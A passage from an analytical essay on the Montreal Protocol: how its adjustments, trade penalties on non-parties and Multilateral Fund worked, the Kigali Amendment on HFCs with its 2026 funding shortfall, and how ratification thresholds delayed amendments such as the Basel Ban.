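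Early projections cited by Gallagher showed chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaking at about 4 parts per billion by 2000 under the terms agreed in London, instead of reaching 6.1 by the middle of the century under the 1987 terms. Adjustments account for only part of this difference, because the London Amendment brought further chemicals under control at the same time.

### Later rounds

After 1992 the parties turned mainly to methyl bromide, to developing countries' deadlines and to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are less damaging substitutes for CFCs.

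- In Vienna in 1995, they agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2010, apart from critical farming uses. Developing countries would freeze their HCFC use in 2016 and end it by 2040.
- In Montreal in 1997, they brought the end date for methyl bromide forward to 2005 for industrialised countries and set one of 2015 for developing countries.
- In Beijing in 1999, they put a declining limit on the CFCs that industrialised countries could still make to supply developing ones, with production to end by 2010.
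- In Montreal in 2007, they sped up the HCFC phase-out. Developing countries' freeze moved from 2016 to 2013 and their end date from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance after that for servicing existing equipment.

The Vienna round also settled how quickly developing countries had to phase out CFCs. The parties let them follow the London timetable with a ten-year delay, which gave them until 2010. The same delay on the faster Copenhagen timetable would have given them until 2006.

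The parties adopted five rounds of adjustments in the 1990s and have adopted only two since. By the end of that decade, industrialised countries had reached the phase-out dates for CFCs and halons, so there was less left to tighten. The next large group of chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), was not on the protocol's list of controlled substances, so the parties needed an amendment to control it.

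In the most recent round, in Quito in 2018, the parties loosened the HCFC rules. Industrialised countries were due to stop using HCFCs in 2020, except to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The parties added exemptions for servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns, and allowed for other uses they might later agree were essential. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* refers to a report in which the treaty's technical panel found a continuing need for HCFCs in some of these uses. Parties can therefore use a power to adjust to relax limits as well as tighten them, and the change binds even those that would have preferred to keep the stricter rule.

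### Voting, dissent and leaving

The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. The texts adopted in 1990, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2018 record that the meeting decided on the changes, and mention no vote count or dissent. This is consistent with consensus but doesn't prove it.

The possibility of a vote may still have mattered. A reluctant government without a veto risks being bound by a limit it had no part in shaping, so it has a reason to agree in return for a later date or an exemption. But the record would look the same if governments had proposed only cuts that everyone was already prepared to accept.

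The London negotiations suggest that the threat of a vote put limited pressure on large consumers. The new voting rule still needed ratification, so the 1987 rule applied, and its consumption test could have made the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union hard to outvote. These countries got the slower timetable they wanted, but the parties had set a date to reconsider it, and two years later they agreed to a faster one.

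DeSombre concludes that the procedure produced major changes more quickly than would otherwise have been possible. The evidence that skipping ratification sped up these changes is stronger than the evidence that the voting rule did. Even when every government at a meeting supports a change, many will take years to ratify it, as the slow progress of the 1997 amendment shows. An adjustment avoids that delay whether or not governments vote on it.

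A party cannot opt out of an adjustment it dislikes, because the protocol forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes to exclude or change a treaty obligation for itself. Gallagher points out that a party is therefore bound even if it stays away from the meeting or votes no. A party that stays in the treaty but ignores the new limit is in breach.

The negotiators did include an opt-out elsewhere in the treaty. They planned a list of products containing CFCs, such as appliances, that parties would stop importing from countries outside the protocol. Parties that object to the list are exempt from the ban. Gallagher thought this weakened the trade rules and suggested letting a majority adopt such lists for all parties.

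The United States had previously opposed this kind of binding decision. In 1982 President Reagan objected to a clause in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea under which changes to the rules on seabed mining would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them. He said that amendments made without the Senate's consent were incompatible with the American treaty process. Yet the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, and according to Gallagher, the adjustment clause seems to have attracted little attention during the negotiations. The clause may have been easier to accept because it covered only the limits on a short list of chemicals.

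A government that cannot accept an adjustment can still leave the protocol. It then avoids the new limit but loses its vote on later ones, and the remaining parties must normally stop trading the listed chemicals with it.

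## Why states accepted binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances

A government that joined the Montreal Protocol could be outvoted and still have to comply, but the parties have made decisions by consensus. In July 2026 a contest for a committee seat threatened to force a vote, which would have been the first failure of consensus in the treaty's 40-year history, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of the meeting.

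There are two main explanations for why governments agreed to the cuts. One is that the rest of the treaty made the cuts easier to accept and more expensive to refuse. The other is that the cuts cost so little that governments would have made them under almost any treaty.

### Expert panels and the evidence on substitutes

Three standing panels advise the parties. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another covers the effects on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes and costs. TEAP has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression.

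Members come from companies, governments and universities. They serve as individuals, and TEAP (2004) states that their opinions do not necessarily reflect those of any sponsoring organisation. The task force behind TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) had 19 experts from 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Uganda and the United States.

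The parties decide what to ask the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. For example, they asked how much money developing countries would need from 2027 to 2029. They told the panel to work independently of the Multilateral Fund's business plan and to use costs from past projects as well as the official cost ceilings. The panel gave them a range and left the decision to them.

Before 1987, the companies that made CFCs held much of the information about substitutes and had little reason to be optimistic about them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, wound down most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The panels also recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs. Electronics firms wanted clean circuit boards and did not mind which solvent they used. In January 1988, the telephone company AT&T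 announced that a solvent derived from citrus peel could replace some of the CFCs it used to clean circuit boards.

In 1989 the first technology panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the five listed CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by that date. The experts also found that existing stocks of halons could supply the most important uses for years, so production could stop before every use had a substitute. Civil aviation still uses halons, and the parties discussed this in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology committees much of the credit for the speed of the later cuts.

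The experts' employers often had a stake in a committee's conclusions. A firm that had invested in a substitute would profit from a ban on the original chemical. But a committee that included rival firms and their customers could challenge a one-sided claim more easily than a government official could.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

When only some countries restrict a product, its manufacture tends to move to the others. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) calls this trade leakage. A country outside the ozone treaty could have attracted CFC factories while benefiting from everyone else's cuts.

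The treaty's Article 4 was meant to prevent this. The original text (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party, its consumption now counted as 100 tonnes instead of 70, so exports to non-parties left less for its own users. The London Amendment later banned such exports altogether.

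The parties could allow imports from a non-party despite the ban if they found that it fully complied with the controls and it had supplied the data to show this. A country could therefore avoid the penalty without signing, but not while it kept its CFC industry growing.

To see how the ban changed a government's choice, take a country that would pay 10 a year to replace its CFCs. It gets nearly all the benefit of a healthier ozone layer whether it joins or not. Losing access to CFCs and CFC products from every other country would cost it 30 a year, and losing access to half of that market would cost 15. (The example leaves out any trade with non-parties that it would give up by joining.)

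| Share of the market inside the treaty | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 | Stay out |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | Stay out |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | Join |
| 90% | 27 | 10 | Join |

Once states that make up a third of the market have joined, joining costs a state less than staying out, and each new member gives the others more reason to join. Barrett developed this argument in an earlier book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The negotiators also made sure that the treaty would start with most of the market covered, by requiring at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, to join before it could enter into force.

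The same arithmetic applies to leaving. When 90 percent of the market is inside the treaty, leaving would cost a government 27. It will therefore stay if tighter limits raise its compliance cost from 10 to 20, but leave if they raise it to 40. The trade ban lets the parties tighten the limits further than they otherwise could, but not indefinitely.

In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, the American official who negotiated the control measures recalled also being responsible for the articles on trade and developing countries. The United States could therefore bargain over the cuts, the trade penalties for staying out and the concessions to developing countries together.

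The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described this use of trade restrictions as novel. According to Routledge, which published Duncan Brack's book on the subject, the book concludes that the restrictions contributed significantly to attracting signatories. The threat was also fairly easy to carry out, because customs officers can identify a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them. Barrett points out that a similar tax on carbon emissions would require officials to work out how each product was made, and that identical products from the same country can have very different emissions.

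### Extra time and money for developing countries

A trade penalty could push developing countries into the treaty without making the substitutes affordable. The 1987 text let them delay the cuts by ten years to meet "basic domestic needs". To qualify, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year, so a country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still be allowed the delay.

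China and India did not sign on these terms. Industrialised countries had caused most of the damage, and their companies would own many of the substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $240 million, a third of which depended on more developing countries joining, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

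The fund pays only the incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million on converting its production line and saves $500,000 in running costs, the eligible cost is $2.5 million. TEAP reports that by the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries.

The London Amendment tied developing countries' obligations to funding from rich countries. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the promised support is inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. The parties must then decide what to do, and until they meet they cannot use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country. These terms made it safer for developing countries to accept further cuts, because rich countries that voted for a faster schedule would also face pressure to pay for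 it.

### The 2026 replenishment

The parties agree on a new budget for the fund every three years. In May 2026 TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1,282 million and $1,755 million for 2027 to 2029, to finish phasing out HCFCs and start reducing HFCs. By the November meeting in Kigali, TEAP had lowered the range to $1,230–1,692 million, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, as the Ozone Secretariat confirmed on 11 November.

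| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, with interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The new total covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need, leaving a gap of $535 million to $997 million. It is still the fund's second-largest budget, before adjusting for inflation. But the new contributions are the lowest since the fund's initial budget, and almost half of the total is left over from the previous period.

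The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate, but many delegates thought it did not reflect developing countries' real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The large carry-over suggests that a shortage of money is not the only thing that has held projects back. But the low end of TEAP's May estimate already assumed that the fund would postpone about $270 million of spending on HFCs until after 2029, so there may be little more it can postpone. If projects fall behind for lack of money, developing countries will have grounds to use the London Amendment's protection.

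### Exemptions for uses without a substitute

Even a well-funded country may have a few uses it can't give up by the deadline. The parties can exempt a use as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no acceptable substitute. Asthma inhalers that contained CFCs were the best-known case. A government applies for a specific quantity, a TEAP committee reviews the request and the parties decide. Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on a penalty to discourage governments from overusing an escape clause. The Montreal Protocol relies on outside review instead, and each exemption covers only one use while the rest of the ban stays in place.

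Methyl bromide has a looser exemption. According to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties may allow whatever amount is necessary for uses they agree are "critical", and fumigation for quarantine and before shipment doesn't count towards the limit. A use can qualify as critical if losing it would cause significant market disruption, which is easier to show than a danger to health. For 2005, when industrialised countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The exempted amounts fell over the following decade.

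These exemptions probably kept the United States inside the system and moving towards a phase-out. They also delayed the cuts the parties had voted for.

### Whether ozone was an easy problem

The rival explanation is that the treaty's design mattered little. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes turned out to be cheap, and the United States stood to gain from acting even if nobody else did. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates, which Barrett reproduces in *Environment and Statecraft*, support the last point.

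| Who makes the 1987 cuts | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| All parties to the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |

Most of the estimated benefit is the value placed on preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future. But even if the agency overestimated the benefit tenfold, acting alone would still have been worth more than six times its cost. Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that such calculations largely explain why the United States supported the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

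The figures also show why the United States wanted a treaty. Other countries' cuts were worth another $2,212 billion to it, at no extra cost. Its share of a $240 million fund was trivial by comparison.

In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries substantially reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, mostly before the treaty required anything, and that the pattern was consistent with countries acting in their own interest. But companies could anticipate the limits and may have cut early because of them. The study also ends before the London and Copenhagen adjustments, so it can't show whether countries would have given up CFCs completely without a treaty.

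In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described a much harder problem, in which the science was unproven, industry resisted, and there was opposition within Europe and the US government. DeSombre likewise notes that negotiations began when both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Substitutes were cheap partly because of regulation. DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce them in about five years if there was a market, and the treaty helped create one.

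American self-interest also does little to explain why developing countries joined, since they had less to spend and more urgent problems. China and India joined soon after the fund was created, which is better evidence that the treaty's design mattered. Ulrich Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) found that countries became more likely to ratify as others did. The trade ban would produce this pattern, but diplomatic pressure could too.

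Comparisons with climate change don't settle whether states accepted binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances because the cuts were easier or because the treaty had a trade penalty. Canada was one of the countries that promised to give up CFCs early. Yet Barrett reports that by 2005 its greenhouse gas emissions were 30 percent above its Kyoto target, and its government had stopped trying to meet it. Cutting greenhouse gases was much harder for Canada, but Kyoto also lacked a trade penalty.

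Methyl bromide is a better test, because the parties regulated it under largely the same rules as CFCs. Gareau (2010) contrasts its delayed phase-out with the success on CFCs. Farmers had no single substitute that worked as well for every crop, and the United States, which had pushed for deep cuts in CFCs, asked for the largest exemptions. The treaty's design could bring in reluctant countries and speed up cuts that the major powers already wanted, but it also allowed a major power more time when it found a cut too expensive.

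## The Kigali Amendment and the limits of adjustment

As the parties phased out CFCs and HCFCs, makers of refrigerators and air conditioners switched many of their products to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases don't deplete ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. World consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without controls, projections showed yearly emissions nearly tripling between 2020 and 2050.

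The parties could not slow the growth in HFC use by adjustment, because HFCs were not on the protocol's list of controlled chemicals and adding a chemical requires an amendment. Even if every government at a meeting had voted to freeze HFC use, the vote would have bound no one until governments ratified the amendment.

It was also unclear whether HFCs belonged in a treaty on ozone depletion. The legal justification was that the parties had promised, in the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, to protect people and the environment from harmful effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical case was easier to make because the protocol had caused much of the growth in HFCs and many uses already had substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption therefore suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' controls on emissions.

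Under the same rule, any limit on nitrous oxide would need another amendment. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho asked for expert advice on the gas, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance that the protocol does not control. It withdrew the proposal during the meeting, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

### Ten years from proposal to legal force

The American environmental group NRDC was among the first to suggest using the protocol against HFCs, in 2008, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), a post on NRDC's own site. Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with another that year. More than 90 countries eventually signaled support, according to Murray's *Support builds for international HFC crackdown*.

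India and China were among those that resisted. They argued that HFCs were a matter for the climate treaties, which placed most of the burden on rich countries, and they worried about the cost of substitutes. China softened its position in 2013, after talks with the United States, and India submitted its own proposal in 2015. That November, in Dubai, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016.

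By then 41 parties had put forward four rival texts, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) sets side by side. India wanted developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs in 2031, ten years later than the North American text proposed. It also wanted the treaty to cover "full conversion costs", including the profits companies would lose by closing factories. At a special meeting in Vienna in July 2016, negotiators drew up a table of each group's preferred baseline, freeze date and first cut. They reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, on the morning of 15 October, after negotiating all night.

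The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. It needed only 20 ratifications, which it had received more than a year earlier. The Vienna Convention's default rule would have required two thirds of the protocol's parties, or 132, to ratify. Because the threshold was so low, the amendment took effect before it bound China, India or the United States. This made no practical difference for China and India, because both ratified in 2021, before their own limits began.

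Ratification therefore took only a little over two of the nearly ten years between the first proposal and entry into force. The parties spent the other seven disagreeing about whether to act and who should cut first. A power to list new chemicals by vote would have saved the two years, but perhaps not much of the seven, because the parties have kept so firmly to consensus. The delay mattered because, at 10 percent growth a year, consumption almost doubles in seven years.

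### Four groups of countries

The protocol had always given developing countries more time. In Kigali the parties also divided the industrialised and developing countries into two groups each, which they had not done for earlier chemicals. The table shows each group's limits as a percentage of its baseline. The limits come from the treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the countries in the two special groups.

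| Group | Baseline: average yearly HFC use in | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
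| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

Each baseline includes part of the country's earlier HCFC allowance, because many companies were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs and would need more HFCs for a while. The developing countries' cuts come late. China's group must be only 10 percent below its baseline in 2029 and 30 percent below in 2035. India's group may still use 70 percent of its baseline in 2046 but must drop to 15 percent in 2047.

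Countries measure HFCs in carbon dioxide equivalents, multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its global warming potential. R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, is half HFC-32, which has a potential of 675, and half HFC-125, which has a potential of 3,500. A hundred tonnes of R-410A count as 208,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a hundred tonnes of pure HFC-32 count as 67,500. A manufacturer can therefore cut its total by about two thirds by switching from R-410A to HFC-32, which is still an HFC.

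Hot countries got further concessions because some substitutes work less well in extreme heat. The parties listed 34 countries that can claim an exemption for three types of air conditioner where no suitable alternative exists. The exemption initially lasts four years and is renewable. To qualify, a country must average at least two months a year with a peak monthly temperature above 35°C.

The parties listed the countries in the special groups in a decision rather than in the amendment itself, so they can move a country between groups without another round of ratification. This may soon matter, because at the July 2026 meeting Azerbaijan, which had just ratified, asked for a discussion of the gentler schedule for Russia and its neighbours.

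### American law before American ratification

The United States had pressed for the amendment since 2009 but did not ratify it until 2022. One obstacle was domestic law. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency make companies already using HFCs replace them, because HFCs do not deplete ozone.

In December 2020 Congress filled this gap with the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, part of a large spending bill. The Act requires the agency to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036, in the same steps as the amendment. The first cut took effect in 2022, three years after the date in the amendment. The Senate consented to ratification on 21 September 2022, as NRDC reported at the time. The vote was 69 to 27, five more than the necessary two thirds, and the United States became a party in January 2023.

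By the time the senators voted, American companies already had to meet the limits. Many manufacturers had supported both measures because they had invested in substitutes and preferred one national rule to rules that differed by state. Ratification required little more of them and protected their access to foreign markets.

The European Union began cutting HFCs even earlier, in 2015, under a 2014 law that predated the amendment. EUbusiness reported that the EU's schedule was stricter than the amendment's. The date a party ratifies can therefore be a poor guide to when its companies start to change.

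Acting before ratifying is still a weaker commitment than ratifying. Until 2023, Congress could have repealed the Act without breaking any promise to other countries. Governments are also most likely to act early when their own industries want them to, as American industry did, so neither example shows that a government would act early on a limit its companies opposed.

The Senate also used its vote to instruct the government to propose that the parties stop treating China as a developing country. An adjustment would not have given it this opportunity, because adjustments do not need a Senate vote.

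### The parties still outside

By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica. Each earlier amendment now has 197 ratifications, though they have had much longer to collect them. The 22 parties still outside are:

- in Africa, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan
- in Asia and the Middle East, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, the State of Palestine, Qatar, Timor-Leste, Uzbekistan and Yemen
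- in the Caribbean and South America, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname
- in Europe, Monaco and Ukraine

Not every country that received easier terms has joined the amendment. Iran, Iraq and Qatar have the latest freeze date, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have the gentler of the two schedules for industrialised countries.

From 1 January 2033 the parties must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the limits. This ban needed 70 ratifications, and the amendment passed that number long ago. A small country that has not accepted the limits and imports all its refrigerants would struggle to keep its existing air conditioners running, unless it could use the protocol's exception for outsiders that prove they comply anyway.

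In 1987 the parties gave outsiders one year before the first import ban. The HFC trade ban starts in 2033, fourteen years after the amendment took effect and a year after India's group has to make its first cut. The long delay spared countries with slow parliaments a sudden loss of supply, but staying outside has also done little harm to their trade so far. The ban may push Jamaica or Qatar to ratify as 2033 approaches. It seems less likely to speed up ratification in Sudan, Yemen or Ukraine, where war is probably a bigger obstacle than reluctance.

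### Results after ten years

The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. In developing countries the fall began in 2023, a year before any of them had to freeze production and consumption.

This is encouraging, but a single year's fall is not yet a trend. For most developing countries, 2022 was also the last year that counted towards the baseline. Importers who expected quotas had a reason to buy heavily until then and use up their stocks afterwards, which would produce a similar fall. Consumption as the treaty defines it also differs from emissions, because the gas in an air conditioner may not leak out for years.

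The early limits are also loose. Suppose a country used an average of 100 units of HFCs a year from 2020 to 2022 and had an HCFC baseline of 80. Its HFC baseline is 100 plus 65 percent of 80, or 152. After the first cut in 2029, it may still use 137 units, over a third more than its average in the baseline years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that 69 of 84 approved national plans set 2029 targets above the country's average consumption in those years (EIA 2026).

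Some countries have exceeded even these limits. EIA (2025) identified 14 countries of concern. In their most recent reports, 11 of them had used at least 25 percent more than their baseline, including two that had used more than double. A few countries have since corrected errors in their baseline figures, so not every reported excess is real.

A larger doubt concerns HFC-23, a by-product of making other refrigerants, which warms the climate 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide. Atmospheric measurements imply that emissions are higher than countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

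### Proposals to speed up the schedule

Once the amendment had put HFCs in an annex, their limits could be adjusted like those on any other listed chemical. The amendment explicitly makes the timetable for developing countries "subject to any adjustments" under Article 2(9).

The parties can also adjust the global warming potentials, and so change how much of a gas a country may use while leaving the percentages the same. The United States, Canada, Mexico and India wanted such changes to require consensus. The final text does not include that requirement, so the ordinary voting rule applies.

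Several experts want the parties to use the power. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, argue that a faster schedule would cost less for almost everyone except the makers of fluorinated gases. They say the extra years once helped developing countries but now leave them buying outdated equipment that uses more electricity. They point to China, where room air conditioner manufacturers have moved from R-410A to HFC-32 far ahead of the timetable because it is cheaper. Zaelke and Osho (2026), in *Climate action whose time is here*, recall that Mostafa Tolba, who helped create the protocol, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, and argue that governments are neglecting the strengthening. Zaelke heads the institute that published the paper by Andersen and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. Kaur and colleagues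 also call for a stronger phase-down.

If companies are switching anyway, as the Chinese example suggests, a faster schedule should be cheap. But it would change little if it only caught up with the market. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection to treaties that states obey easily. A tighter schedule would have the most effect on uses where switching still costs money, but it would also meet more resistance there.

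Governments have not taken up the idea. The July 2026 agenda included no proposal to speed up the schedule, and the Secretariat's summary of the November meeting in Kigali mentions no change to it. At that meeting, Rwanda promoted the Friends of the Kigali Amendment, a group of governments and other supporters that it had relaunched in September. The group's priorities are universal ratification, faster implementation, funding, and help from industry, according to RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026).

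By contrast, the parties first tightened the CFC limits within three years of signing the protocol. A faster HFC schedule would need the support of most developing countries in any vote, and they have just accepted a budget well below the estimated cost of the existing schedule. India's group will not have a final baseline until 2027.

The next change could be a two-year delay to the freeze for India's group. In 2016 the parties asked the protocol's technology panel to consider whether the group should get this extra time if demand for cooling grew quickly. The panel published a review in May 2024, and the parties responded by asking it for an update on substitutes, costs and supply in its 2026 assessment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*.

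## Amendments delayed or defeated by ratification

The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, but amendments to the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste, must be ratified by three quarters of the parties. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. The ban did not enter into force until 2019.

Drafters usually choose one of four tests for entry into force.

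- Some require a fixed number of ratifications. The Basel Convention itself took effect in May 1992, ninety days after the 20th country had joined, as the Basel Convention's *Text of the Convention* records.
- Others require a share of the parties, usually two thirds or three quarters.
- A few name particular states, all of which must ratify.
- Some require every party to ratify. States are still choosing this rule. An amendment of January 2026 to a treaty on compensation for nuclear damage, which the UK government (2026) has published, will take effect only when all the parties have accepted it.

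### How long each rule takes

Under a three-quarters rule, an amendment to a treaty with 190 parties needs 143 ratifications. If 48 governments do nothing, the amendment stays out of force, even if none of them objects or gives a reason.

Slow governments and hostile ones affect the rules differently. Suppose each willing government has a one in ten chance of ratifying in any given year. The table shows the year by which an amendment would more likely than not have met each test, first if all 190 governments are willing and then if 50 never ratify.

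| Rule | Ratifications needed | All 190 willing | 50 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 20 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Two thirds | 127 | Year 11 | Year 23 |
| Three quarters | 143 | Year 14 | Never |
| Five named states | 5 | Year 20 | Never, if one of the five refuses |
| Every party | 190 | Year 54 | Never |

Governments don't ratify at random, so real delays will differ from these. But the example shows that an amendment can take more than a decade to enter into force even if no government opposes it. It also shows that a single refusal can decide the outcome under a three-quarters rule, because the amendment can still enter into force after 47 refusals but not after 48.

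The low fixed number is reached quickly because it requires few ratifications. In year 2, the amendment would bind only about 36 of the 190 parties, even if all of them were willing to ratify.

### Which parties count towards the share

Treaties also gain members while an amendment is waiting, which complicates a share rule. Suppose the treaty had 120 parties when they adopted the amendment, and 70 more states joined later. If the rule refers to the parties at the time of adoption, the amendment needs 90 ratifications from the original 120, and ratifications by newcomers don't count. If it refers to current parties, the amendment needs 143 ratifications from all 190.

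| Original parties that ratify (of 120) | Newcomers that ratify (of 70) | Counting parties at adoption | Counting current parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20 | In force | 31 short |
| 80 | 70 | 10 short | In force |
| 85 | 40 | 5 short | 18 short |

Either method can be the easier one. Under the current count, each new party raises the target by three quarters of a ratification. The gap grows by that amount unless the new party also ratifies the amendment, in which case it shrinks by a quarter. It therefore takes three new parties that ratify to offset one that doesn't.

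The main legal dispute over the Basel ban was how many ratifications it needed. Article 17(5) of the convention required acceptance by three fourths of the parties "who accepted them", which could mean several things. In 2004 the secretariat asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, whose advice the Basel Convention website reproduces. The office replied that when a treaty is unclear, the UN Secretary-General counts current parties. The convention then had 159, so on that basis the ban needed 120 ratifications, and the number would rise as more states joined. But the office added in 2007 that the parties were free to agree on another reading.

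Campaigners for the ban accused its opponents of using the current count to stall it, according to the Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment*. In Cartagena, Colombia, in 2011, the parties decided that ratification by three quarters of the parties at the time of adoption would be enough, according to the text quoted in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*. This meant 66 of the 87 parties of 1995, by the count in the Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*. When the ban had 75 ratifications, only 51 counted toward the 66.

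The last two ratifications needed came from Saint Kitts and Nevis, on 29 August 2019, and Croatia, on 6 September. The ban entered into force on 5 December 2019 and had 104 parties in August 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Wijziging van het Verdrag van Bazel*. The convention has 191. If the threshold were based on the current number of parties, the ban would need 144 ratifications and be 40 short. Without the 2011 decision, it would not be in force today.

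Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and India had all opposed the ban, but in 2011 they stopped resisting its entry into force, according to The Maritime Executive's *178 Countries Agree to Allow the Ban on Exports of Toxic Wastes*. They gave up little, because the convention's amendment clause, reprinted in the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle*, binds only the parties that accept a change. None of the five had ratified the ban by April 2026, according to the Basel Action Network's *Country Status*.

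### Indifferent governments

The table compares the Basel ban with four other amendments that were slow to enter into force or never did.

| Amendment | Date of adoption | Ratifications required | Entry into force | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Ban Amendment | 22 September 1995 | Three quarters of the parties at adoption (66 of 87) | 5 December 2019 | Opposition from some exporting countries and a dispute over counting |
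| Article VI of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1 October 1999 | Two thirds of current members (120 in 2025) | Not in force; 70 acceptances by April 2026 | Probably indifference, with a rising threshold |
| Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 19 November 1999 | All 30 signatories | Never | NATO members withheld ratification to put pressure on Russia |
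| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 8 July 2005 | Two thirds of current parties (102 of 152) | 8 May 2016 | Indifference and slow domestic legislation |
| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment | 8 December 2012 | Three quarters of the parties (144 of 192) | 31 December 2020 | Most of the governments that had to ratify had no targets under it |

The amendment on nuclear material is the clearest case of delay through indifference. The original convention dealt mainly with material in international transport. The amendment also required countries to protect their nuclear plants, and material in domestic use and storage, from theft and sabotage. No group of states campaigned against it, but two thirds of the parties took almost eleven years to ratify it. The United States had promoted the amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2008, but Congress did not pass the criminal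 laws needed to carry it out until 2015.

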